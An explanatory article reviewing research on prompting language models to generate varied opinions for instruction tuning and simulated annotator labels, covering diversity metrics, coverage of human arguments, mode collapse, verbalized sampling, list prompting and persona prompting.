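# Diverse opinions from language models as training data for instruction tuning and subjective labelling

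## What is the proposal, and what terms does it rest on?

A large language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text written by many people with conflicting views, so a single model can produce arguments for several sides of a contested question. For example, when asked whether it is rude to leave a party early, it can write a dozen opinions, some saying yes and some saying no, each with a reason. Developers routinely train new models on text that older models wrote, so opinions like these could also serve as training data.

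The proposal comes from *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?* (Hayati, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a study of how many distinct opinions a model can give on one subject. It is a single sentence on future work, which mentions "curating diverse data for open-ended tasks" and gives varied outputs for instruction tuning and labels for subjective tasks as examples. Hayati and colleagues did not train a model on the opinions they collected. Filled out, the proposal is roughly that a developer prompts a model for as many opinions as it can give on a question and discards the incoherent and repeated ones. The developer then either keeps the rest as alternative good answers or treats each as the judgement of one member of an imaginary panel of annotators (people who label training data).

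The appeal of using language models is their lower cost. Hayati and colleagues start from the premise that gathering opinions from people of different backgrounds takes too much time and money, and newer price comparisons partly support them. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, a human label cost about 8.3 cents and a label from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about a tenth of a cent. But the gap depends on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates a cost per example of at most a quarter of a cent for a model on the researchers' own machines, but about 36 cents for GPT-5.2 Pro, which is close to the combined cost of three crowdworkers. Written opinions from people can also be inexpensive. Hayati and colleagues paid crowdworkers $2 to write at least three opinions for and three against each of five statements,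 which comes to less than seven cents an opinion. And a low price only helps if the model's opinions vary as people's would.

### The training terms

A model trained only to predict web text does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model on pairs (x, y), in the notation of the survey *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (2025), where x is a request in ordinary language and y is the response the developer wants.

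The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts an existing model so that the given responses become more probable. For each pair, training lowers the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the t-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the response. Nothing in this formula requires one response per request, and that matters for the proposal. Suppose the training set answers the same question ten times, seven times in favour and three times against. The loss is lowest when the model answers in favour with probability 0.7. So SFT can pass on proportions as well as content, and whoever assembles the set chooses those proportions, knowingly or not. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, rely on the same property when they suggest training on more text from a population in order to represent it better.

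Preference data instead record which of two responses to the same request a person judges better (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). Developers typically fit a second model, the reward model, to many such choices, then train the language model to produce responses that it scores highly. Sorensen and colleagues object that this procedure assumes an average human preference and treats variation among people as noise. People could compare model-written opinions to produce preference data, but Hayati and colleagues had in mind using the opinions themselves as responses for SFT.

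Synthetic data are training data that a model wrote or labelled. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a method that yields billions of request-and-answer pairs from about 18 million templates, but the content of those pairs comes from documents that people wrote. The opinions in the proposal come only from the model, so the data will lack any view that the model never produces.

Curating such data takes five stages: generate candidate opinions, measure how varied they are, select a subset, train a model on it, and check whether the model's own answers became more varied. Researchers seldom measure diversity in both the data and the model's answers. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) examined 188 papers that quantified diversity. Of these, 86 measured a system's output, and only four measured both the input data and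 the output.

### One post, five annotators

Labelling is subjective when careful people can disagree without any of them making a mistake. Judging whether a post is hateful is a standard case. Suppose five people label each of three posts:

| Post | Votes for "hateful" | Votes for "not hateful" | Majority label | Label distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | hateful | 1.0 / 0.0 |
| B | 3 | 2 | hateful | 0.6 / 0.4 |
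| C | 2 | 3 | not hateful | 0.4 / 0.6 |

Majority voting gives A and B the same label, although two of five readers dissented on B, and gives B and C opposite labels, although they differ by a single vote. The label distribution, meaning the share of annotators who chose each label, preserves these differences, and a classifier can learn from it to predict 0.6 for post B instead of 1. Five votes give only a coarse estimate, however. If 60% of a population would call a post hateful, a random panel of five will still return a "not hateful" majority about 32% of the time. Larger panels would reduce this error, and simulated annotators could supply them cheaply.

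Perspectivism is the view that annotators' disagreement is information to keep. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, review more than 110 works on the subject and trace disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators. Any of these could explain the two dissenting votes on post B. The post might be ambiguous or lack context. The guidelines might not explain whether sarcasm counts. Or the annotators might differ in their values and backgrounds, or in how much attention they were paying. Xu and Jurgens also report that people's moral values influence their judgements of offensiveness more than their geographic or cultural background does, a finding that suits the proposal.

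Some of this variation is not worth keeping. Xu and Jurgens also cite work in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time across four tasks. Perspectivism does not require researchers to preserve the effects of slips and fatigue, but these still shape the label distributions they collect from people. An opinion with a reason attached can represent disagreement that comes from values or from a different reading of the post, but not these errors. A simulated panel might therefore include every real viewpoint and still fail to match the human label distribution.

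### Varied in what respect?

Two opinions can differ in their wording, their meaning, or the values behind them. Among opinions on whether it is good to work hard, "Effort pays off" and "Diligence brings rewards" differ mainly in wording (lexical diversity). "Hard work gets you promoted" and "Hard work raises your salary" also differ in meaning (semantic diversity), but both appeal to career success. "Hard work takes time from your children" appeals to family instead (perspective diversity). Hayati and colleagues set out to obtain this third kind.

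A dataset can have much more of one kind of diversity than another. In *emb-diversity*, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The two sets were almost equally varied in meaning, scoring 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models on a measure defined below, but the human essays varied much more in style, scoring 0.348 against 0.089. The similar scores for meaning are probably weaker evidence than they look, because both sets cover the same range of topics, which would itself make the essays vary in meaning.

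The common measure of diversity in wording is Self-BLEU. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that counts how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. In *Texygen*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) applied BLEU to a model's own output by scoring each generated sentence against all the others and averaging the scores, so a high Self-BLEU means low diversity. Self-BLEU is a poor guide to diversity of opinion, because "I support the ban" and "I do not support the ban" share most of their words, while two paraphrases of one view may share almost none.

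Mean pairwise cosine distance is intended to measure how much texts differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The cosine distance between texts i and j is 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), which is 0 when their embeddings point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The score is the average distance over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n texts. Hayati and colleagues apply it to the reasons that models generate for their stances.

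Mean pairwise distance has a defect that matters for curation: it can score a set of two opinions higher than a set of ten. If five of ten texts are copies of one opinion and the other five are copies of another, at distance 1 from the first, then 25 of the 45 pairs have distance 1 and the rest have distance 0. The score is 25/45, or 0.56. Ten different opinions, each at distance 0.5 from every other, score 0.50.

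In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) found the weakness in practice when they tested 21 embedding-based measures on datasets in which they controlled the number of categories (variety), how evenly the items fell into them (balance) and how far apart the categories lay (disparity). With sentences from Wikipedia, mean pairwise distance tracked the true ordering only about half as well as it had with simulated data, and they advise against using it. Graph entropy, which is calculated from the distribution of each text's distances to the others, did best overall. The results shifted somewhat with the choice of embedding model. The ranking of measures may not carry over to opinions, because the categories were Wikipedia topics rather than stances on a contested question.

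A third measure, the effective number of categories, begins by sorting the opinions into groups. Say that ten opinions rest on four different reasons, with seven opinions giving the first reason and one giving each of the others. The shares pₖ are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their Shannon entropy is

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ = 0.94,

and the effective number is its exponential, e^0.94, or about 2.56. The set contains four reasons, but it is only as varied as a set with about two and a half equally common ones. An even split among the four would score exactly 4, and ten opinions with the same reason would score 1.

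Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, use the effective number for the factual claims in models' answers. They prefer it to a plain count, which ignores each category's share, and to entropy, whose logarithmic scale makes ratios meaningless. Going from four equally common categories to eight doubles the effective number but raises entropy by only 50%. Because a varied source keeps yielding new categories as sampling goes on, they trim their samples to the same estimated completeness before comparing models. For opinions, the effective number has the further limitation that it ignores how different the categories are. Four versions of one argument count as much as four opposed arguments if they are sorted into separate categories.

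### Covering every view or matching the proportions

All three measures rise with spread, but more spread is not always better. If 80% of people hold one view of a policy, 15% hold a second and 5% a third, a dataset that matches the population has an effective number of 1.85, while one with equal numbers of all three views has an effective number of 3. A developer who raises the score above 1.85 is therefore moving the dataset away from what people think. The score also doesn't show which view is most common. If the rarest view made up 80% of the dataset and the most popular made up 5%, the effective number would still be 1.85. The collision ratio, which divides how often two of a model's answers coincide by how often two of the population's do, would not change either. Detecting the swap requires comparing the dataset with a survey of people, view by view.

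Sorensen and colleagues distinguish Overton pluralism, which means presenting every reasonable answer to a question, from distributional pluralism, which means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. Hayati and colleagues worked on the first goal, coverage. They say they did not compare the model's opinions with those in the real world, and they leave that to future work with polls. The example in their main prompt contains five agreeing and five disagreeing opinions, which is sensible for coverage but arbitrary as a proportion.

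For instruction tuning, either coverage or matching proportions can make sense as a goal. Coverage suits someone who asks for the arguments about assisted dying, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest training a model to combine varied answers into one response. A model that stands in for human annotators has to reproduce the proportions of their opinions. If it supplied one "hateful" opinion and one "not hateful" opinion for every post, posts A, B and C would all receive the distribution 0.5 / 0.5, and the differences between them would be lost.

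Coverage requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and it risks false balance when a fringe view appears beside a well-supported one. Matching proportions means repeating harmful opinions as often as people hold them. It also requires choosing a population to match. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists several candidates (global users, local communities, domain experts, historically marginalised groups), whose views would differ and change over time. Sorensen and colleagues point out that, for many open-ended requests, it is unclear whether any data exist on how often people would give each answer.

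## How many different opinions can one model give?

Nobody has a complete list of the opinions people hold on a subject, so it is hard to check directly how many of them a model covers. Hayati and colleagues instead asked models to keep writing opinions on a statement and counted how many different values those opinions appealed to. The study dates from 2023 and was revised in 2024, and the newest of its six models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, came out in 2024. Its counts are therefore out of date, but other researchers still use its two prompting methods.

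### Naming the value before the argument

In criteria-based prompting, a model gives each opinion in three parts: a stance (agree or disagree), a few criteria (words or short phrases for what matters to the person holding the opinion), and a reason. The idea comes from debating, where a speaker often builds a case around one theme, such as creativity. If the model states its criteria before its reason, different criteria should lead to different reasons.

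GPT-4 gave opinions for and against one of the statements, "It's good to be a hard worker." In one opinion, it agreed because hard work makes people productive and successful, and it listed "productivity", "success" and "goals" as criteria. Another supporting opinion used the criteria "fulfillment", "achievement" and "self-esteem", and a third used "resilience", "determination" and "hardiness". One opposing opinion was that hard work can cause exhaustion ("work-life balance", "burnout", "stress"), and another was that it can take away time at home ("leisure", "family", "health").

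In the prompt, Hayati and colleagues asked the model for as many opinions as possible "from different people" and included a worked example, which is another statement with ten opinions filled in. To test whether the criteria help, they compared this prompt with a free-form version that differs only in omitting them. They used 500 statements from SOCIAL-CHEM-101, a collection of social norms written by crowdworkers, and 67 claims from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views. The scores below are mean pairwise cosine distances between the reasons, so a higher score means more variety.

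| Model | Social norms, free-form | Social norms, with criteria | Debate claims, free-form | Debate claims, with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.388 | 0.392 | 0.370 | 0.378 |
| GPT-4o | 0.353 | 0.355 | 0.348 | 0.376 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.315 | 0.320 | 0.316 | 0.312 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.287 | 0.310 | 0.237 | 0.283 |
| Mixtral | 0.266 | 0.319 | 0.135 | 0.191 |
| GPT-3 | 0.195 | 0.267 | 0.153 | 0.205 |
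| GPT-4, no worked example | 0.318 | 0.289 | 0.267 | 0.241 |

The criteria helped the weakest models most. GPT-3's score rose by 37% on social norms, and Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, scored 42% higher on debate claims. GPT-4's scores barely changed, and Llama 3's fell slightly on debate claims. Stronger models probably gain less because they already vary their reasons without a reminder. The small differences mean little anyway, because the score, mean pairwise distance, can be higher for two repeated opinions than for ten different ones.

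For GPT-4, the worked example mattered much more than the criteria. Removing the example lowered the free-form score on social norms from 0.388 to 0.318, and adding criteria without the example lowered it further, to 0.289. Hayati and colleagues suspect that the word "criteria" confused the model when no example illustrated it. The example also seems to affect how many opinions a model gives. GPT-4 averaged 6.8 opinions without it and 9.9 with it, while Llama 3, Mixtral and GPT-4o averaged between 9.0 and 10.1. Hayati and colleagues maintain that the example does not determine the number, since some answers were shorter, but these averages are suspiciously close to the ten opinions in the example. Showing five examples instead of one made the reasons less varied, apparently because the models imitated the examples more closely.

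Human readers did not clearly notice the benefit. Three crowdworkers compared GPT-3.5's opinions with and without criteria and chose the more diverse set. For social norms, the majority chose the criteria-based set on 58% of statements for the agreeing opinions and 60% for the disagreeing ones. There were 50 statements, so 60% is only 30 wins, which chance could easily produce. On 30 debate claims, the figures were 37% and 53%. Yet GPT-3.5 is one of the models whose embedding scores rose significantly on both datasets.

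### Asking again until the values repeat

Criteria-based prompting with the worked example yields about ten opinions per statement. Hayati and colleagues added a second method, step-by-step recall, to find out where GPT-4 runs out of new opinions. GPT-4 first writes a single opinion. The next prompt includes that opinion and asks for two in total, and later prompts raise the total by three at a time, up to 20. Because each of these prompts contains the earlier opinions, the model can avoid repeating them. Negatively-correlated sampling uses the same idea. The first opinion also shows the model which format to use, so the prompt needs no example from another statement.

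GPT-4 may write "joy" in one opinion and "happiness" in another, so counting distinct values requires grouping similar words. Hayati and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the criteria for each statement into clusters of words with similar meanings, and they used the number of clusters as their measure of perspective diversity. Two people inspected 1,159 clusters from 100 statements. They judged that about 81% of the clusters contained only words with similar meanings, and they agreed with each other 89% of the time.

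Some of the faulty clusters grouped opposites ("distractions" with "concentration"), and others grouped causes with their effects ("internet addiction" with "social isolation"). These errors merge different values and make the count too low. GPT-4 could also have put synonyms in separate clusters, which would make the count too high, but the annotators checked only whether the words within each cluster belonged together.

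Even a perfect count of clusters would not give the number of opinions. The three agreeing opinions about hard work contain nine criteria. If "success", "goals" and "achievement" form one cluster and "resilience", "determination" and "hardiness" form another, then "productivity", "fulfillment" and "self-esteem" each stand alone, making five clusters from three opinions. All five concern what hard work does for the worker, so a stricter reader might see a single perspective.

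Hayati and colleagues ran step-by-step recall on social norms and debate claims, and on two further tasks with 200 items each. In one task GPT-4 had to judge whether a post was hate speech, using posts whose hostility is implicit. In the other it continued a short story from a collection called Moral Stories. After 20 opinions, the median number of clusters per statement was:

| Task | Median clusters | Highest count for any item |
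|---|---|---|
| Social norms | 8 agreeing, 7 disagreeing | 17 agreeing, 16 disagreeing |
| Debate claims | 7 agreeing, 7 disagreeing | 17 agreeing, 14 disagreeing |
| Hate speech | 4 "hate", 5 "not hate" | 14 "hate", 16 "not hate" |
| Story continuations | 20 | 47 |

Opinions clearly repeat in the first three tasks. Ten agreeing opinions on a social norm typically fall into only eight clusters, even though each opinion in the published examples has two or three criteria. For hate speech, GPT-4 gave three nearly identical reasons for the label "hate" on a post telling people in burqinis that they are not welcome at a pool: exclusion and belittlement, then discrimination, then intolerance and bigotry.

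Hayati and colleagues conclude that more subjective tasks give the model more room for different perspectives. That is plausible, but their counting method exaggerates the gap between stories and the other tasks. A story continuation has no stance, so they count clusters across all 20 continuations, whereas they split the 20 opinions on a social norm by stance and count each side separately. Adding the two sides together would give social norms roughly 15 clusters, much closer to the 20 for stories, though hate speech would still have only about nine.

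The average number of clusters was still rising for some tasks when the experiment stopped at 20 opinions, so these medians are not upper limits either. Hayati and colleagues had tried 30, 50 and 100 in a pilot, but running every variant would have cost too much. They expect that more requests would keep producing new story continuations but would add less for labelling.

When asked for 20 opinions, GPT-4 gave equal numbers for and against on 199 of the 200 social norms. For hate speech, it did so on 125 of the 200 posts. If the opinions were counted as simulated annotators' votes, all 125 posts would have the same even split. The opinions may be useful as a list of reasons, but their proportions mostly reflect GPT-4's tendency to balance the two sides.

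### One person, two people or three?

Hayati and colleagues also asked crowdworkers for at least three opinions on each side of 100 social norms and all 67 debate claims. GPT-4 extracted and clustered the criteria in their responses. On social norms, people's opinions formed 9.2 clusters on the agreeing side and 10.0 on the disagreeing side, compared with 8.1 and 7.9 for GPT-4's own opinions. On debate claims, the counts were 10.6 and 11.0 for people and 7.9 and 8.3 for GPT-4.

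These averages probably combine the opinions of three people, which would explain why they exceed GPT-4's even though the study also finds that one person tends to produce fewer clusters than GPT-4 and two people roughly match it. Hayati and colleagues do not say this outright, but the number of participants implies three writers per statement. Each worker handled a batch of five statements, so the 100 social norms make 20 batches, and 60 people took part. The 67 debate claims make 14 batches, and 42 people took part.

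The comparison with a single person favours GPT-4, because each worker had to write only three opinions per side, with a bonus for writing more, while GPT-4 wrote about ten. A comparison with three workers is fairer, since together they wrote at least nine. The three workers produced one to three more clusters than GPT-4, whose count was 11% lower for agreement with social norms and about a quarter lower for debate claims.

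The human figures have problems too. GPT-4 chose criteria for its own opinions as it wrote them but had to infer people's criteria afterwards, and the two procedures may yield different numbers of criteria words per opinion. Some human opinions are also labelled with the wrong stance. For the claim that a child's struggles in school are virtually always the parents' fault, the published "agree" opinions attribute the struggles to natural differences between children, poverty and undiagnosed learning disabilities, which are all arguments against the claim.

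### Similar counts, different values

Two sets of opinions can form the same number of clusters without sharing any values, so Hayati and colleagues also compared the criteria words that models and people used most often. GPT-4's overlap with people was 46% for agreeing opinions and 40% for disagreeing ones, while the overlap for Llama 3 and Mixtral was between 26% and 30%. Hayati and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's lead may be partly an artefact, because GPT-4 extracted the human criteria and may have tended to use its own vocabulary.

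People who agreed with a social norm most often cited "trust" as their criterion, while all three models often cited "responsibility" and "safety". People who disagreed most often cited "personal growth", while the models cited "freedom" and "autonomy". Of the three models, only Llama 3 shared people's emphasis on trust and personal growth. A training set made from these opinions would therefore present disagreement with social norms as a demand for independence more often than people do.

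The people in this comparison were a narrow group. All lived in the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or the United Kingdom. Of the 60 who wrote about social norms, 47 were white and 45 had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Hayati and colleagues leave writers from other cultures, opinion polls and training on model output to future work.

### Do the methods still work on newer models?

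The most direct reuse of criteria-based prompting is in *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026), a system that turns online discussions into news articles presenting several viewpoints. Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4o for six opinions per statement, giving it criteria but no worked example, and measured diversity in the same way. The scores were 0.466 on social norms and 0.478 on debate claims, well above the 0.355 and 0.376 that Hayati and colleagues obtained from GPT-4o with an example. Giving the model related documents lowered the scores slightly, to 0.441 and 0.448.

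This seems to reverse the earlier finding that criteria need an example, but Ghosh and colleagues used their own subsets of statements and asked for fewer opinions, and it may be easier for a model to keep only six opinions distinct. GPT-4o was also already two years old. Ghosh and colleagues did not run a free-form prompt on the same statements, so the scores do not show whether the criteria helped.

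Step-by-step recall has had a somewhat better test, though on names instead of opinions. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) asked four models to name people in various professions, such as writers who inspire them, and measured how evenly the names were spread over nationalities, ethnicities and regions on a scale from 0 to 1. Three rounds of recall raised GPT-4o's score from 0.315 to 0.378, and the other three models gained about 0.05 each. Simply asking GPT-4o to be as diverse as possible raised its score nearly as much, to 0.370. Prompting in several languages did better than recall on all four models.

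*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) compares ways to diversify seven models' answers to 100 contested questions from real users. In one condition, which resembles recall without criteria, the model answers and is then asked neutrally what other thoughts it has, with its earlier answers still in view. Over three rounds, this produced more varied opinions than separate single answers did, for every model. Later rounds kept adding opinions even after the average distance between opinions had levelled off.

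Yao also found that telling a model to consider diverse perspectives had a negligible effect when each answer came from a separate request. In that setup the model cannot see its earlier answers, so it may give the same balanced answer each time. Hayati and colleagues avoid this problem by collecting many opinions in one context, and that alone may explain part of their prompts' success.

### How much of what people write do models cover?

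Hayati and colleagues compared numbers of clusters and the most common criteria, but they did not measure what share of people's opinions GPT-4 reproduced. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this share for newer models and longer texts in *Argument Collapse*. Their human sample was 1,039 short essays from 195 *New York Times* debates. For each debate, they asked models from five companies to write as many essays as there were human writers, all in one response, and to vary the central claims as widely as possible. A language model then judged which essays made substantially the same main argument, and its judgements matched those of two human annotators 93% of the time.

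Individual models covered only about half of the distinct human arguments, from 50% for Claude to 55% for Gemini. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, most of the five models produced the argument that hand washing saves lives, but only one produced the argument that religious purification is a search for the sacred. Coverage was similar (54%) on six recent *Boston Review* debates published after at least three of the models were trained, so familiarity with the debates does not explain the results.

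Gemini's essays were the most varied in this experiment, but they covered barely more of the human arguments than Claude's did. Of Gemini's main arguments, 82% appeared only once in a debate, compared with 65% for people and 58% for Claude. Much of the added variety consisted of arguments that none of the human writers had made. Depending on the model, between 40% and 52% of the main arguments had no human counterpart. A count of criteria clusters, like the one Hayati and colleagues used, would give these arguments as much weight as any others.

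Some of them may still be opinions that people hold. The human sample has only about five essays per debate, and a second group of five writers would also miss many of the first group's arguments. Coverage of 50% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what coverage a second group would reach.

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, compare models with a human benchmark. They split human responses into two equal groups and measure how much of the first group is covered by the second, and how much by an equally large set of model responses. A response is covered if a response from the other set is close enough to it in embedding space. For example, a model's suggestion to use a rope to lasso cattle covers "Lasso cattle" and "Lasso cows and steer", but not "Wear it as a belt".

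One of Yang and colleagues' tasks, Harry Potter fan fiction, included human passages for comparison, which Hayati and colleagues did not collect for their story continuations. The second group of human passages covered 89% of the first. Five open models covered 53% on average at the more random of two sampling settings and 40% at the less random one. The models were more likely to cover typical passages, with familiar characters and settings, than unusual ones, such as those in fragmentary prose or with characters from outside the Harry Potter books. These models are small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues sampled from them without using criteria or recall, so stronger models with better prompts might do better.

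Coverage was better in a study of book reviews. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, sorted the sentences of human reviews into topics and then checked which topics appeared in reviews by five models. Some combinations of model and prompt covered nearly the full range, but the rarer topics appeared less often than in human reviews, and new reviews added little variety after about the first hundred.

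In the essay study by Kim and colleagues, combining the output of all five models raised coverage to 74%. Together, the models reproduced 98% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 68% of those that a single person had made. A developer who collects opinions this way can expect to get the common ones, but may need people to supply many of the rest.

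## Which other ways of prompting yield varied data?

Sending a model the same question many times is the simplest way to collect more opinions, but most of the answers will be near-copies. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city anywhere in the world. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model concentrates on a few typical answers even though many would be acceptable.

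### Why asking again adds little

Much of the collapse happens in post-training, the stages that turn a predictor of web text into an assistant. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame typicality bias, which is people's tendency to prefer familiar-sounding text even when it is no better. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. They used base models, which are trained only to predict text, to calculate how probable each response was. When one response was more probable by one standard deviation, its odds of being rated more helpful were 42% to 47% higher, depending on the base model.

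A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward model scores a response by its true usefulness plus α times its log-probability under the base model. Training then maximises this score, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. Among equally useful answers, the result is

p(y) ∝ p_base(y)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose three equally good opinions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the base model. If γ is 3, training changes these to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, so the rarest opinion appears in about 1 in 20 answers instead of 1 in 5.

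Typicality bias is probably not the whole explanation for mode collapse. Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems from Tülu 3, a family of open models with a published version from each stage of training. The base model scored 45.4%. Supervised fine-tuning, which came before any training on preference data, lowered the score to 20.8%, and preference training lowered it further to 10.8%. Mode collapse is also not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the dataset, outputs can be more varied than the data they should match.

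Raising the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities of the possible next tokens, adds less useful variety than one might expect. Banayeeanzade and colleagues attribute this to what they call a failure of shape calibration, in which a few acceptable tokens take nearly all the probability and the rest is spread over a long tail of acceptable and nonsensical tokens. A higher temperature moves probability into the tail, but much of it goes to the nonsensical tokens.

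Developers can also discard low-ranked tokens. But models do not reliably rank acceptable tokens above unacceptable ones (a failure of order calibration), so any cutoff either keeps some unacceptable tokens or discards some acceptable ones. These losses multiply over a long text. If a cutoff strict enough to keep the text sensible discards 10% of the acceptable tokens at each of 20 steps, only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the good texts can still be generated. Larger models were only slightly better at ranking tokens.

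### Asking for probabilities

In verbalized sampling, the developer prompts the model for several answers at once, each with a probability. For the question about leaving a party, the prompt might read: "Give five opinions on whether it is rude to leave a party early, each with its probability, sampled at random from the full distribution." The developer repeats the request until there are enough opinions. To get more unusual ones, the developer can request only answers with a probability below 0.10.

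Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to whatever the prompt requests. If asked for one joke, it gives the most typical joke. If asked for a list, it gives a typical list, which contains several jokes but doesn't show how common each one is. A request for probabilities should produce a typical distribution, which does show this. As evidence, they had Claude 4 Sonnet name US states with probabilities, and the result was close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. Matching web text would not be enough to match a population's opinions, because a view's share of web text depends on who writes online and how much.

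In their tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as separate requests. Its advantage over a plain list of five was smaller. People rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), with these averages:

| Task | Separate requests | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
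| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. For stories, it came from the probabilities.

These experiments measured variety of wording, meaning, plot and style, but not of viewpoint. The closest to a test of opinions was a simulation of conversations in which one person asks another to donate to a charity. With verbalized sampling, the simulated donations were distributed more like those of real participants. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned on the human conversations.

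The evidence on quality is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that both plain lists and basic verbalized sampling lowered quality, particularly in smaller models. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that verbalized sampling produced better and more varied stories than ordinary sampling in two small open models on two story-writing tasks. Quality rose by 1 to 7 points and diversity by 11 to 15 points, both on scales of 100. They did not test a plain list, so the gains may not have come from asking for probabilities.

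Zhang and colleagues also used each method to generate 1,000 maths questions, had another model solve them, and fine-tuned three small models on the solutions. Training on the repetitive questions from separate requests lowered average accuracy on three maths tests from 32.8% to 30.6%, while questions from plain lists raised it to 34.3% and those from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%. But a maths question has one correct answer, so the experiment did not test training on several conflicting answers to the same question.

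### Asking for everything in one list

List prompting asks the model for multiple answers without their probabilities. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) add "List all the possible answers you can think of" to the question in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*. As in step-by-step recall, the model can see its earlier answers.

Liu and colleagues score a set of answers by its diversity coverage. They remove answers that mean the same as an earlier one, add up the quality scores of the rest, and divide by the highest total that the same number of answers could reach. They found verbalized sampling about as good as a plain list, or worse. The figures below are percentages for open-ended requests such as "Tell me a funny joke", after 50 and 200 answers. The template is Zhang and colleagues' published version, except that Liu and colleagues asked for "all possible" responses instead of "five".

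| Prompt | GPT-4o, 50 answers | GPT-4o, 200 answers | Llama 8B, 50 answers | Llama 8B, 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 11.0 | 24.8 | 10.0 | 26.1 |
| Plain list plus probabilities | 8.7 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 23.8 |
| Template without probabilities | 7.3 | 16.9 | 8.9 | 24.6 |
| Template with probabilities | 7.3 | 17.5 | 9.1 | 25.5 |

Asking for probabilities in the plain request made the results worse, but asking for them in the template made no difference or helped slightly. Much of GPT-4o's deficit therefore comes from the rest of the template, which also asks for each answer in a separate tagged block.

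The results do not flatly contradict the original claims, because Zhang and colleagues compared lists and verbalized sampling at five answers per request, whereas Liu and colleagues let the model decide when to stop. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that plain lists often beat every earlier method they tried, on models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They suggest that their results differ from the original paper's because they tuned the length of the lists and collected up to 512 responses per prompt, compared with roughly 8 to 32 in earlier work. They also excluded low-quality answers from the diversity score, so the lists did not win by including them. For someone collecting a large dataset, a plain list looks like the better starting point.

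Asking for a list of answers produces more variety but lower quality. When Liu and colleagues picked a model at random for each request, 50 separately requested answers included about 14 distinct ones, with an average quality of 4.9 out of 10. Lists produced about 28 distinct answers, but average quality fell to 3.7. Later items on a list were worse than earlier ones. On one set of requests, listed answers were also about two-thirds shorter than single answers, which could matter a good deal for opinions because a shorter answer has less room for a reason.

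Both Liu and colleagues and Geng and colleagues measured variety of meaning, not of viewpoint.

### Writing as someone else

Persona prompting asks the model to write as a person described in the prompt, for example, "You are a PR manager. Is it rude to leave a party early?" Developers can take thousands of such descriptions from PersonaHub, a collection written by language models.

Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, tested whether detailed persona descriptions make the generated text more varied. They combined 100 creative writing requests with 100 personas, each in a detailed and a short version. For example, one short version was "a PR manager", and the detailed version added expertise in publicity strategy and in press releases for influencers. One of their measures was the compression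 ratio, which is how much a compression program shrinks the text. Repetitive text shrinks more, so a lower ratio means more varied wording.

| Condition | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Short persona | 2.71 | 2.30 |
| Detailed persona | 2.71 | 2.27 |
| No persona, length limit | 2.57 | 2.29 |

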